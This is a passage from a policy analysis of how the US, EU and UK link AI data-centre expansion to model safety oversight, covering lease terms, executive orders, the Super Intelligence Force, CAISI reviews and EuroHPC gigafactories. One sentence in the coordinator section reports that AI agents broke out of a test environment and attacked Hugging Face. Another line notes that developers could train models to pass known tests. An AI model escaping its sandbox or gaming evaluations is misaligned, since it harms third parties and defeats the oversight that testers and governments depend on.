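Another term required the data centre's owner or operator to sign a memorandum of understanding with the AI Safety Institute. The memorandum was meant "to facilitate collaborative research and evaluations" of the models at the site to assess national security and other significant risks. The institute had made voluntary testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, and the order would have made such agreements a condition of using federal land.

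The evaluation term covered many models, including any that a company merely ran or stored at the site. But it did not specify which tests the institute would run, when a company had to submit a model, or what result would be unacceptable. A company could have let the institute test a model, learned that the model gave competent help with a cyberattack, and kept it running without breaching the term.

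The order's capacity term was more specific than its safety term, with one date for starting construction and another for full operation. But the dates were targets, and the order named no penalty for missing them and did not say how many megawatts the sites should provide. An official could still have checked on 1 January 2028 whether a data centre was running at full capacity, but would have had no comparable way to tell whether the evaluations had achieved anything.

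Nothing in the order gave an official power to halt a data centre because of what a model had done in a test. The closest provision let the Defense Department set penalties, but these concerned the protection of hardware. Another lease term required companies to work with the government on regular assessments of their models' implications for national security, but specified no result that would stop anything. The order also left environmental law in force, so a threat to an endangered species could have held up construction.

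The order did not forbid such a power either, and the Secretaries could have tried to negotiate one into a lease. There were also reasons for the softer wording. Companies may show testers more if the testers cannot shut them down, and in January 2025 there was no agreement on how dangerous a test result had to be to justify a halt. But without such a power, a company could ignore the testers, as the AEC ignored its experts over the Fermi reactor.

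The order allowed one company to own a data centre, another to operate it and others to work there as tenants. The owner or operator had to sign the memorandum, but the tenants might control the models. A signatory without access to a tenant's model could not have given the institute access to it, so the agreement would have worked only if the signatory's contracts had required tenants to provide that access.

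### What replaced the order

On 23 July 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14318, which revoked Biden's order. The new order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), aims to speed up construction on federal and private land. It defines a data centre project as one that needs more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI. It also covers things data centres depend on, such as chips, networking equipment, power lines, gas turbines and nuclear equipment, and the factories that make them.

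A project qualifies for help if it meets any one of four tests:

- its sponsor has committed at least $500 million;
- it adds more than 100 megawatts of electricity demand;
- it protects national security;
- the Secretary of Defense, the Interior, Commerce or Energy designates it.

Every data centre project passes the second test because the definition already requires more than 100 megawatts, so the tests screen only the suppliers.

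The Commerce Department must set up a financial support programme, which could include loans, grants, tax incentives and promises to buy a project's output. Other agencies must speed up permits, offer land, and identify types of work that can skip a full environmental review. The order also presumes that federal financial aid covering less than half of a project's cost does not by itself trigger such a review. This presumption would apply, for example, to a $4.9 billion federal loan for a $10 billion project.

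Very few security provisions remain. Agencies must identify existing financial support "consistent with the protection of national security", and the Defense Department must consider security when it leases land on military bases. The terms on model weights, evaluation, investors, clean power and American chips are gone, as are the dates for construction and full operation. The new deadlines apply to the agencies instead of the data centres.

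The White House's AI Action Plan, published the same day, still called for technical standards for high-security data centres, mainly for military and intelligence use. By then the Commerce Department had renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI still makes voluntary testing agreements with AI companies, but the new order does not require a company on federal land to sign one.

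### The Energy Department's sites

In July 2025 the U.S. Department of Energy chose four of its sites for private data centres. All four have a history in nuclear research or production. The table shows each site's progress as of the latest reports.

| Site | Developer | Planned size | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho National Laboratory | None apparently announced | Not settled | Department sought bids in September 2025 |
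| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | None | Two plots, 245 acres in total | Department was turning down bids in August 2026 |
| Paducah, Kentucky | Brookfield, with NextEra supplying power | 1.8 gigawatts | Developer chosen in July 2026; lease unsigned in late August |
| Savannah River, South Carolina | Amentum and partners | 1 gigawatt | Lease negotiations announced in July 2026 |

In Idaho, the Department of Energy had identified nearly 44,000 acres for possible leasing and planned to choose developers by 19 December 2025, according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025). The department offered developers little besides land and a quick environmental review. Hogan Lovells' *DOE opens the door to AI data centers and energy projects* explains that they could not use the department's own power network or its water rights. They would pay rent mainly in cash, according to Holland & Knight's *DOE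 opportunity to lease INL land for AI data centers*.

Idaho and Tennessee may yet get data centres through a separate programme for nuclear campuses. On 1 December 2026 the department picked Oklahoma, Tennessee and Utah to draft agreements, while talks with Idaho continued (Boise State Public Radio's *Utah, Oklahoma, Tennessee chosen to host new nuclear campus* (2026)).

The Department of Energy received bids for Oak Ridge by its December 2025 deadline. Pounds's *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* reports that the department was rejecting them for the time being to concentrate on Paducah and on Portsmouth, a former uranium plant in Ohio. A spokesman gave no other reason and did not rule out data centres at Oak Ridge later. The department's *Reuse of Wartime Lands in Volunteer State* (2026) promotes the area as a centre for the nuclear industry, with about $10 billion of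 announced private investment.

Paducah is the furthest along of the original four. Brookfield, an investment firm, will develop and operate the campus. NextEra Energy plans to build 2 gigawatts of gas generation and up to 2.6 gigawatts of battery storage for it, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026). The department expects construction to finish in 2031. The companies say 2032, and they expect the site to have more than 1.2 gigawatts for computing (Rigzone's *DOE, Private Partners Launch $100B Data Center Project in Kentucky*). That is more than the largest AI data centre has today. When the department announced the project, Brookfield was still looking for companies to use the space, according to WTOP News' *Federal government to turn a Kentucky uranium plant into an AI data* (2026), so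 it was not yet known whose models would run there.

The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that maintains nuclear weapons, is the landlord at Savannah River. It chose Amentum, an engineering contractor, to negotiate a lease in phases. The data centre would run on gas at first and on nuclear power later, according to MeriTalk's *NNSA Selects Amentum for AI Data Center Project*. DC BLOX, a data centre company, has announced that it is Amentum's partner for digital infrastructure.

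The largest project is at Portsmouth, which was not one of the original four sites. Rigzone reports that a group led by the Japanese investor SoftBank plans a 10-gigawatt data centre there, with 9.2 gigawatts of new gas generation. The project's lease was also unsigned in August 2026.

The department's Paducah announcement covers jobs, electricity bills and completion dates but not model evaluation or the protection of weights. MeriTalk reports that the Savannah River lease depends on "safety and security reviews" but does not say what they will examine. At a working nuclear site, reviewers may well examine the plant and its perimeter but not the models.

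### Too many conditions, or too little security

People who wanted faster construction could object that Biden's order attached many duties to its offer of federal land but provided no funding. Developers could easily avoid all the lease terms by building on private land. The Trump administration made a broader version of this complaint in its AI Action Plan, which promised to reject "radical climate dogma and bureaucratic red tape".

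The objection is strongest on clean power. The gas plants planned for Paducah and Portsmouth would have broken the lease terms unless they captured nearly all their carbon dioxide, and so would the first phase at Savannah River. If gas is the quickest way to power those sites, the clean power term would have delayed them or driven the developers elsewhere. (Gas is not all that quick, given the six-year wait for a new turbine.)

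The objection is much weaker for the evaluation term, because signing a memorandum with a testing body does not delay the building of foundations or the delivery of transformers. One could reasonably drop the clean power term and keep the evaluation term, but the revocation removed both.

The projects are behind the original timetable even though the conditions were dropped. Biden's order allowed three months from opening the competition to choosing the winners, but this took about eight months at Paducah and ten at Savannah River. Paducah's completion date is at least three years after the original target of the end of 2027. The conditions could still have caused delays, since the original timetable was very optimistic and nobody ever tried to meet it with the conditions in place.

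Critics on the other side could say that the security terms were too weak to protect frontier models from theft. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND described five levels of security, the highest of which should withstand a top-priority operation by the most capable governments. They thought a company would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it. Biden's order did not name any of these levels and relied on available standards and the government's existing rules for cloud services, which were not written with the theft of frontier models in mind.

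The dates made this worse, because the Defense Department's stricter hardware rules were due by 14 January 2026, two weeks after companies were supposed to start building. Some protections, such as thick walls or separate rooms for sensitive equipment, are cheap to include in a design but expensive to add later. Applicants had to submit security plans in advance, but they would have written them without knowing the final rules.

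The leases would also have covered only part of a company's operations. A developer might train a model on a well-guarded federal site and then run it in a dozen ordinary data centres, and a thief would target the least protected copy. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has proposed a coordinator to oversee AI infrastructure more widely.

### Writing a stop clause into a lease

A lease has some advantages as a way to impose safety duties. The government can set terms for its own property without a new law, and a lease lasts for decades, whereas a grant gives the government much less leverage once the company has the money. A signed lease also survives the revocation of the order behind it. Biden's conditions disappeared so easily because no company had signed a lease containing them. If companies had signed such leases, the Trump administration would have needed each company's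 agreement to change them, though Intel's contract shows how readily both sides may agree to drop a condition.

Ending the lease over a breach is too drastic to be a credible threat. About 70 percent of the $100 billion planned for Paducah would go on equipment, by Brookfield's estimate. If that equipment lasts five years, it loses about $14 billion in value each year, so shutting the whole campus would waste roughly $38 million a day. Officials would hesitate to do that over one model, and banks might refuse to lend to a project that faced the risk. Eviction might not stop the model either, because its developer could copy the weights to another data centre.

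A narrower clause would be easier to use. It could require the operator to suspend a particular model if CAISI found that the model had crossed a threshold written into the lease, while other customers' work continued. The operator would have to include the same clause in its contracts with tenants, along with a duty to give CAISI access to their models. An independent reviewer could hear an appeal within a few weeks. The developer could still move the model to private land, so it would also have to promise not to run the model elsewhere during the suspension.

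The more a developer needs the site, the more conditions it would accept. Power is scarce, so a campus with its own generators is worth some concessions. As of late August 2026, the department had not yet signed the leases for Paducah or Portsmouth.

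## A single federal coordinator: the proposed AI infrastructure czar and the Super Intelligence Force

In 2025 the Institute for Progress (IFP) proposed that one official, an AI infrastructure czar, should coordinate both the expansion and the protection of American AI data centres. In October 2026 President Trump named Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton as AI czar and put him in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. Unlike the czar IFP proposed, Clayton has no known responsibility for building data centres. The Force also has no known power to stop a data centre project.

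### Special Compute Zones

IFP wanted the government to set up Special Compute Zones, regions where companies could quickly build AI clusters of at least 5 gigawatts. (A cluster is a group of connected computers that can train a model together.) In the last part of its *Compute in America* series, IFP estimated that 5 gigawatts was about 50 times the size of the largest clusters then running. That is still about five times the power of the largest AI data centre in November 2026. The zones would eventually total tens to hundreds of gigawatts.

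The government would pick places where power plants are easiest to build, such as federal land, existing nuclear sites and coal plants close to retirement. It would speed up permits and help finance new power plants. In return, AI companies would have to protect their models against the best foreign intelligence services.

The bargain could work because electricity is worth far more to an AI company than it costs. IFP estimated that a data centre cost about $45,000 per processor to build, or $11,250 a year over four years. Power cost about 5 percent of that annual figure, roughly $560. A company whose processors sit idle for a year for lack of power therefore wastes about as much as it would spend on twenty years of electricity, so it should accept some fairly expensive conditions to get power sooner.

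### Why companies buy too little security

IFP justifies the security conditions by arguing that the market fails to provide enough security. Suppose two developers are racing each other, and strong security would slow either of them by four months. If both adopt it, neither gains on the other, but if only one does, it falls four months behind. Each does better in the race by skipping it, whatever the other does, so both end up with weak security even if they would have preferred that both have strong security.

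Now suppose a zone supplies power nine months sooner to any company that accepts the security rules. A company that accepts them is then five months ahead of one that refuses, so accepting them no longer puts it behind its competitors.

The result depends on the company's alternatives. If it can buy its own generators, as Anthropic did in September 2026, and get power only two months later than in a zone, it gains just two months by accepting the rules. A law binding every American developer would not have this weakness, though it would not cover foreign competitors.

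Even a company with no rivals would probably spend less on security than the public would want, because a stolen model could hurt people who have no dealings with the company. IFP thinks that money alone would not be enough, because private companies lack the expertise to keep out the most capable attackers without help from the intelligence agencies.

### The czar's tasks and borrowed powers

Tim Fist, IFP's director of emerging technology, set out the job in rebuilding.tech's *Establishing Special Compute Zones*. The president would appoint someone with experience in the executive branch, a deep understanding of energy infrastructure and the ability to work closely with companies on security. The czar would lead a review to choose the zones and then work with other agencies to:

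- put priority ratings under the Defense Production Act on orders for gas turbines, high-voltage transformers and switchgear, and on materials such as the silicon steel in transformer cores;
- lend money under the same Act for new kinds of power plant, on condition that companies invest in security;
- shorten or avoid environmental reviews, partly through emergency provisions and a national security exemption from the Endangered Species Act;
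- write stricter security standards, screen staff, protect shipments of equipment and send in a "red team" of friendly attackers to look for weaknesses.

Priority ratings would help the first zone much more than the twentieth, because they only change which buyers are served first. One 5-gigawatt zone running on gas would take about 8 percent of the gas turbines the world can make in a year, so twenty zones would take a year and a half of production. The loans in Fist's version would pay for advanced geothermal plants and small reactors, which might eventually reduce demand for turbines but would not increase the supply.

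The czar would also depend on other officials for most of these powers. Presidents have delegated the power to rate orders to the Secretaries of Commerce, Energy, Defense and a few other departments. A finding by the Secretary of Defense triggers the exemption from the Endangered Species Act. (That exemption would remove one of the few outside checks on federal projects that come close to a veto.) Unless the president gave the czar some of these powers directly, the czar would have to persuade each Secretary.

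IFP asked the Trump administration for a new executive order to fix three faults in Biden's: it did too little about permits and equipment shortages, required clean power, and had security terms that were too weak. Trump's July 2025 order made progress on the first and removed the clean power requirement, but it also dropped the security terms. Companies now get much of the help that IFP wanted to make conditional on better security.

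### Who would judge the models

The safety measures in IFP's plan mainly protect against theft and sabotage. The red team would try to break into a data centre, and would have no reason to examine what the model inside might help a paying customer do. Fist's list of agencies includes the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the parent of the testing body CAISI, but he assigns it security work.

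A czar could also ask CAISI to test the models, but would then have to weigh a bad result against the czar's own construction schedule. The Atomic Energy Commission's commissioners faced the same conflict when their experts advised against the Fermi reactor.

IFP's market-failure argument also applies to model safety, since a developer that delays a release to run more tests falls behind one that doesn't. A zone could offer faster power in return for testing as well as security. IFP later examined some of these risks in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* (2026). The paper found evidence of rapid progress towards AI that does AI research without people, but found its effect on the pace of AI progress and its potential harms less well understood. It still supported some preparation, partly because a public backlash could lead to badly reasoned measures such as broad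 bans on new data centres.

### The Super Intelligence Force

The federal government had already tried a coordinator for data centres. In September 2024, the White House (2024) announced a Task Force on AI Datacenter Infrastructure after a meeting with industry. According to the American Public Power Association, the National Economic Council, the National Security Council and the deputy chief of staff's office led it together. The task force was to align data centre policies with economic, security and environmental goals.

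Trump's Super Intelligence Force focuses mostly on AI's risks and America's lead in the technology. He announced it on social media on 4 October 2026, using his preferred name for AI. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) quotes the post, in which he tells the Force to coordinate federal efforts to keep America ahead in AI and to protect the interests of all Americans.

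The White House gave no official details of the Force's powers when Trump announced it, but the *Wall Street Journal* and *Politico* saw a copy of its charter, according to UA.News' *Trump announces creation of Super Intelligence Force in US*. The members and outside participants reported so far are:

- Clayton, as chair;
- three vice chairs: Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, head of the federal personnel office;
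- Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth;
- two outsiders, the former AI czar David Sacks and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice.

The Super Intelligence Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Its main task is to produce a report within 120 days on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the dangers of too much regulation. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, it may also consider whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to get around their models' safeguards. Its subjects include energy, but as something AI might endanger. The known parts of the charter do not give it a capacity target, a list of sites or any role in chip production.

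The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, which started the 120-day period for its report (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*), so the report is due around 12 February 2027. The Force may not last much longer than that, since the White House said the meeting had established it for 120 days (CNA, *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*). If so, it could recommend a policy on expansion but could hardly carry one out.

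At that meeting the members asked the president's science advisers for a study of three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". They also divided up the work:

| Work | Led by |
|---|---|
| Early warnings from AI companies about hacks, breaches and other failures | Michael |
| Critical infrastructure | Kupor |
| Law enforcement and consumer protection | Ferguson |
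| Carrying out the voluntary White House Accord with AI companies | Clayton and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross |

The members discussed no new laws or rules, according to the White House account in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that the leaders still warned AI companies that they would not tolerate late notification or a failure to take responsibility. But Clayton told CNBC that the FTC or the Justice Department would handle any enforcement.

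The Justice Department has since set up its own task force, announced on 5 November. It coordinates the department's AI investigations and serves as the main contact for Clayton's group, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. Prosecutors can act against people who use AI to break the law, but this does little to stop a model before anyone has misused it.

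At the Force's meeting on 12 November, Michael described progress on national standards for AI companies to report incidents, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. The Force also discussed how to get banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered cyberattacks without fear of legal consequences. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which works with those industries on this problem, was not on the Force when Trump announced it (Geller, 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*). The White House does not appear to have announced a budget or permanent staff for the Force.

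### The case for a coordinator, and Warner's objection

Coordination is attractive because many agencies have some responsibility for AI. An AI company that discovers its model has attacked someone may have to deal with the FBI, CISA, the Pentagon and the Commerce Department. A single reporting system would be quicker and harder to evade. In 2026, OpenAI and other companies disclosed several such incidents weeks or months late. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, supported the new task force in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*. He thinks self-regulation can work only if companies collaborate with the government and others.

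Clayton argues that leading in AI makes the country safer because it can better handle the risks, especially from adversaries. In the multitask model, this is the claim that γ is negative, so more effort on capacity makes safety easier. The claim is plausible for defence against foreign hackers. It is much less convincing for the danger that takes up most of the Force's time, since OpenAI's agents were among the most advanced in the world when they broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

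Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed Clayton's appointment but said a new leadership role was not enough. According to MeriTalk's report on the Force's creation, he complained that nobody knew what authority the role carried, or whether Clayton would develop safety standards or review the most advanced models. Representative Lori Trahan objected that the Force had no strategy backed by Congress. At its first meeting, the Force partly answered Warner's question by planning a reporting system and commissioning a study, which suggests it is at least working on standards. It has still not claimed any power to review models.

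### CAISI and Executive Order 14409

CAISI is the main federal body for testing AI models, but it cannot order a developer to change or withhold one. Its director changed in 2026, and the post apparently lacks anything like the eight-year term that protects the head of Naval Reactors.

Testing became more important to the White House that year. In May, NIST announced plans involving a new multi-agency task force to evaluate leading models before release, which *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* called a sharp reversal of the earlier hands-off policy. On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks companies to give the government early access to their models. An earlier version allowed 90 days for this voluntary review, but the final order allows 30, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

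The order deals mainly with hacking. The House Republican Policy Committee's summary (2026) describes models that can find unknown weaknesses in software and carry out complex attacks with little human help. The order creates a classified system for assessing these abilities, and the government will work with industry to choose "trusted partners" that will get early access to frontier models.

In August, officials told companies that they would not publish the framework for the reviews. Fortune (2026) reported that only companies that might take part would see the details. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported that industry figures worried other firms would stay out because they knew too little about the framework.

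The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) has promoted two changes to the order: independent assessment of models and published criteria for choosing trusted partners. Its *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* summarises both. There is a good reason to keep some tests secret, because a developer could train its model to pass them and a hacker could learn from them. That reason does not apply to the criteria for partners. If those are secret, nobody outside the government can tell whether officials chose a partner because it needed protection, as a hospital network might, or because it had connections in the White House.

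Neither change would determine what happens when a model does badly in a review. The reviews are voluntary, and no published rule requires the developer to delay the model.

### Convening, commanding and stopping

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has used something close to stop authority over AI models. In June 2026 he imposed export controls on Anthropic that in effect required it to get a licence. The dispute ended with the company's Fable and Mythos models being taken down, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026).

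Lutnick's department also pays for chip factories, manages the government's stake in Intel, must set up financial support for data centres, and houses CAISI. So he is closer than Clayton to the official that IFP imagined, and he faces the same conflict between promoting an industry and restraining it. The table applies the five questions to all three.

| | IFP's proposed czar | Super Intelligence Force | Commerce Secretary |
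|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity target | Czar recommends zones for clusters of at least 5 gigawatts | None known | Companies decide; the department finances some projects |
| Judge of safety | Security agencies, on theft and sabotage | Science advisers study AI risks in general | CAISI, on models that companies submit |
| Stop authority | Agencies could withhold help, but not halt a model | None known | Export controls |
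| Trigger | A broken security commitment | None | The Secretary's judgement |
| Review | Not specified | Trump and Wiles receive the report | The president; courts only to a limited extent |

Export controls are an awkward way to stop a dangerous model. Congress designed them to keep technology from foreigners, so they fit badly if a model used only in America endangers Americans. The export control law also exempts most decisions made under it from the usual court review. This gives companies limited protection against a mistaken or vindictive order and leaves the public with no protection if the Secretary decides not to act.

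An emergency would expose the limits of a coordinator who can only convene. Suppose CAISI finds on a Monday that an unreleased model can take over the controls of a power grid, and the developer plans to release it on Friday. Clayton could call the company, gather the Force and brief the president. The company might well agree to wait, to avoid defying the White House in public. If it refused, Clayton would need Lutnick to impose export controls, or Trump to order another department to find a legal basis for acting. If Lutnick thought the release was good for American business, the decision would go to the president, who would not be bound by any test result.

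A coordinator with real command over construction would need at least some of the powers that Congress and the president have given to the departments, such as rating orders, approving loans and setting binding deadlines for permits. None of those powers would stop the Friday release. To stop it, an official would need legal power over the developer or the data centre and would have to hear about the problem in time. The Force could help with timely notice if its report recommends a legal duty to notify the government, but only Congress could enact that duty.

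## The European Union and the United Kingdom: where capacity and safety bodies sit

The European Union's AI Office can have a dangerous AI model taken off the market, and the Super Intelligence Force has no equivalent office. But the AI Office has no formal say in which data centres receive EU money. In the United Kingdom, one department promotes data centres and also employs the government's model testers, who have no legal power to stop anything. Neither the EU nor the UK appears to have a published rule that makes support for a data centre depend on the results of model safety tests.

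### How EuroHPC buys and governs computers

European governments share the cost of supercomputers through the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), a body in Luxembourg that the EU set up in 2018. For the most powerful machines, the EU can pay up to half the purchase price, and the countries involved pay the rest. Germany's JUPITER cost about €500 million, and EuroHPC paid half. It ranks among the world's ten most powerful computers, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026).

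In January 2026 the Council of the European Union extended EuroHPC's remit to AI gigafactories, which are data centres large enough to develop and run very large AI models. *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) also raised the EU's maximum contribution to EuroHPC to €4.12 billion, which participating countries must at least match.

The European Parliament, which had only an advisory vote, backed the plan by 604 votes to 37 in December 2025 but wanted to define a gigafactory as having more than 100,000 advanced AI processors, according to the European Parliament's *European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC)* (2025). The ministers chose a looser definition, and their preamble mentions three to four times as many chips as Europe's most powerful existing AI sites have.

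EuroHPC's Governing Board selects the gigafactories. The European Commission, which represents the EU, holds half the votes, and the participating member states hold the other half. A decision needs the support of the Commission and at least 55 percent of those states, which must represent at least 65 percent of the participating states' total population. The Commission can therefore block any choice but cannot make one alone.

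In decisions about the public body that oversees a particular gigafactory, states vote in proportion to the money they have committed to the site, and a proposal needs 75 percent of all votes to pass. If one state commits €120 million and another commits €80 million, they hold 30 and 20 percent of the votes, and the Commission holds the other 50 percent. The Commission and the larger contributor can decide without the smaller one because they have 80 percent. The Commission and the smaller contributor have only 70 percent, so the larger contributor has a veto.

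### Seven gigafactories, none under contract

EuroHPC opened bidding on 30 July 2026 for up to seven gigafactories. The table gives the main terms from EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026), with chips counted as equivalents of Nvidia's H100, an AI processor released in 2022.

| | Medium sites | Large sites |
|---|---|---|
| Number planned | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum chips in the first phase | 25,000 | 40,000 |
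| Minimum chips after expansion | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| Minimum power for computing after expansion | 120 MW | 150 MW |
| EU money for the first phase, per site | €100 million | €200 million |
| Further EU money, per site | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |

At these minimum sizes, the seven sites together would have 930 megawatts, less than the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle has now. Bidders may build more but won't get more EU money for it.

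The EU plans to contribute €1 billion to the first phase and up to €4 billion to the expansion. National governments must at least match both amounts. The Commission hopes the resulting €10 billion will attract another €20 billion from private investors, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost*. But the €4 billion depends on the EU's 2028–2034 budget, which politicians have not yet agreed on.

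Public authorities will pay by buying computing time over five years, starting when a site is ready to operate. This resembles Pfizer's vaccine contract, under which the government paid only on delivery. This arrangement protects taxpayers from paying for an unfinished data centre, but the companies have to raise the money for construction first.

The EU can fund at most 17 percent of the cost of the computing equipment, so equal national funding would bring the public share to at most 34 percent. That calculation excludes buildings, staff and electricity, according to Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*, which relays another outlet's reporting. EuroHPC expects a gigafactory to cost at least €4–5 billion. The €400 million of firm public money for a large site is therefore at most a tenth of the total, which limits how many conditions governments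 can attach before companies decide to build without public money.

Interest looked strong at first. The Commission expected four or five proposals and received 77, covering 60 locations, its executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen said in ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026). But the call for bids opened more than six months late, and planned public support had fallen from €20 billion to half that, according to e15's *Česko má šanci na technologickou investici za desítky miliard*. In October the Commission postponed the November deadline after receiving no bids, as Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported. (That is weaker evidence of disinterest than it sounds, because bidders on large contracts often wait until the last few days.)

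The deadline for medium sites is now 4 February 2027. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) explains that member states needed more time to get the money through their national budgets. For large sites, EuroHPC's page still listed 3 December 2026 in late November, but El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* reports an extension to 30 December to give those bidders more time. The Commission still expects to choose winners in early 2027 and start construction that year.

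Some doubts are about customers. Fakti.bg reports that industry experts said very few companies want to rent computing power to train their own models. Deutsche Telekom is considering a bid but is wary of the economics, while Telia and Nokia have formed a group to build linked sites in four Nordic and Baltic countries (TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance*).

EuroHPC also has little control over its chip supply. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, but the chips will still be American (Stan, 2026, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*).

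### What the AI Office can do

The AI Office is part of the European Commission. It enforces the rules on general-purpose models in the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. These models, such as those behind chatbots, can do many different tasks, and their developers have had duties under the Act since August 2025. The strictest duties apply to models that pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of those models must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

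On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. Through the AI Office, it can:

- demand documents and information from a developer;
- evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary;
- require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model;
- fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

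This is much closer to stop authority over models than anything in the American arrangements, apart from the Commerce Secretary's improvised use of export controls. It also has a clearer trigger, since the Commission can require a developer to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about one. The Commission still has plenty of room for judgement, and the Court of Justice can review its decision. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

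Even the smallest gigafactory could train a model that falls under the strictest duties. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a large training run might achieve 40 percent of that. At that rate, 25,000 chips would perform 10¹⁹ operations a second and pass the 10²⁵ threshold in about 12 days.

### Whether a safety finding can affect a gigafactory

No rule links a gigafactory's funding or its customers' access to the AI Office's findings. The regulation on gigafactories gives the AI Office no role. EuroHPC scores bids on their technical quality, likely impact and finances. One technical criterion includes "security and trustworthiness", but EuroHPC applies this to the service a site would provide, before anyone knows which models will run there.

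Each gigafactory will have a public governance body made up of the Commission and the states that pay for it. Under the rules that the Council of the European Union adopted, the operator needs this body's approval for only three things:

- giving access to foreign organisations that might threaten the EU's strategic interests, autonomy or security;
- making major changes to the site's ownership or finances, or moving critical assets out of the EU;
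- significantly changing the site's strategic purpose.

None of these would let the body halt a European company's training run because its model was dangerous.

The tender requires gigafactory projects to comply with the AI Act, but the Act's duties for general-purpose models fall on the developer, who may only be renting chips. If a French developer trained a model at a gigafactory in Spain and the AI Office found that the model helped users break into hospital networks, the Commission could order the developer to withdraw it. EuroHPC would keep paying the gigafactory, and the developer could keep renting its chips to repair the model or train the next one. Cutting off the chips might be a mistake if the developer needed them for the repair.

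Safety rules could indirectly affect who runs or uses a gigafactory. The operator will also offer ready-made AI models to public bodies and small companies, so it could itself breach the Act and put its contract at risk. EU financial rules exclude bidders guilty of grave professional misconduct, which might include a serious breach of the Act. The Governing Board could also refuse the EU's share of computing time to developers with unresolved safety findings, though they could still rent the site's remaining capacity commercially. These routes are untested because no gigafactory exists and the enforcement powers are only a few months old.

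The tender's rule on users may be the best basis for a stronger link. EuroHPC JU requires operators to screen users of the whole site, including those who rent through another cloud company. Biden's lease terms had no such rule for tenants. The European screening covers who the users are and whether they threaten EU interests. The EU could add a question about whether the AI Office has restricted a user's model.

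The AI Office is also more closely tied to expanding compute than it looks. It is part of the Commission's digital department, which also handles EuroHPC, and Virkkunen is responsible for both. The office has its own unit for promoting AI innovation. Information could therefore pass easily between the people who investigate a model and those who fund the computers it runs on. But Virkkunen, who called the latest gigafactory delay "very regrettable", has a reason to avoid a dispute with the companies likely to use the gigafactories.

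### A chip target without anyone to deliver it

The EU wants to make 20 percent of the world's chips, by value, by 2030. The European Chips Act of 2023 was supposed to help it reach that target. In April 2025 the European Court of Auditors, which checks EU spending, concluded that the Act was very unlikely to be enough. The Commission itself forecast that the EU's share would rise from 9.8 percent in 2022 to 11.7 percent in 2030.

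The auditors estimated that the EU would need to roughly quadruple its production capacity, because it has to double its share of a market that may also double in size. If the market does double, European output could grow by 140 percent and the EU's share would still reach only the forecast 11.7 percent.

The auditors' main explanation was that nobody at EU level controlled the necessary investment. They put expected funding under the Act at €86 billion by 2030, but the Commission was responsible for only €4.5 billion of it, about 5 percent. National governments and companies were to provide the rest, and the Commission had no mandate to coordinate national investments towards the target. The €86 billion was also small next to the €405 billion that the leading manufacturers had budgeted for investment in 2020–2023.

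European chipmaking also depends on a few very large projects, so one cancellation can make a forecast badly wrong. Intel planned to spend €30 billion on two factories in Magdeburg, Germany, with about €10 billion in German subsidies. It postponed them in September 2024 and cancelled them in July 2025. The Commission can block government subsidies for a factory, but it could not make Intel build one. The auditors also cited high energy costs, dependence on imported raw materials, export controls and a shortage of skilled workers, and better coordination would do little about most of these.

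The Act gives the Commission some power over existing factories, though using it would not produce any more chips. If member states declare a supply crisis, the Commission can require certain subsidised chipmakers to put orders for critical industries first, much like a priority rating under the American Defense Production Act.

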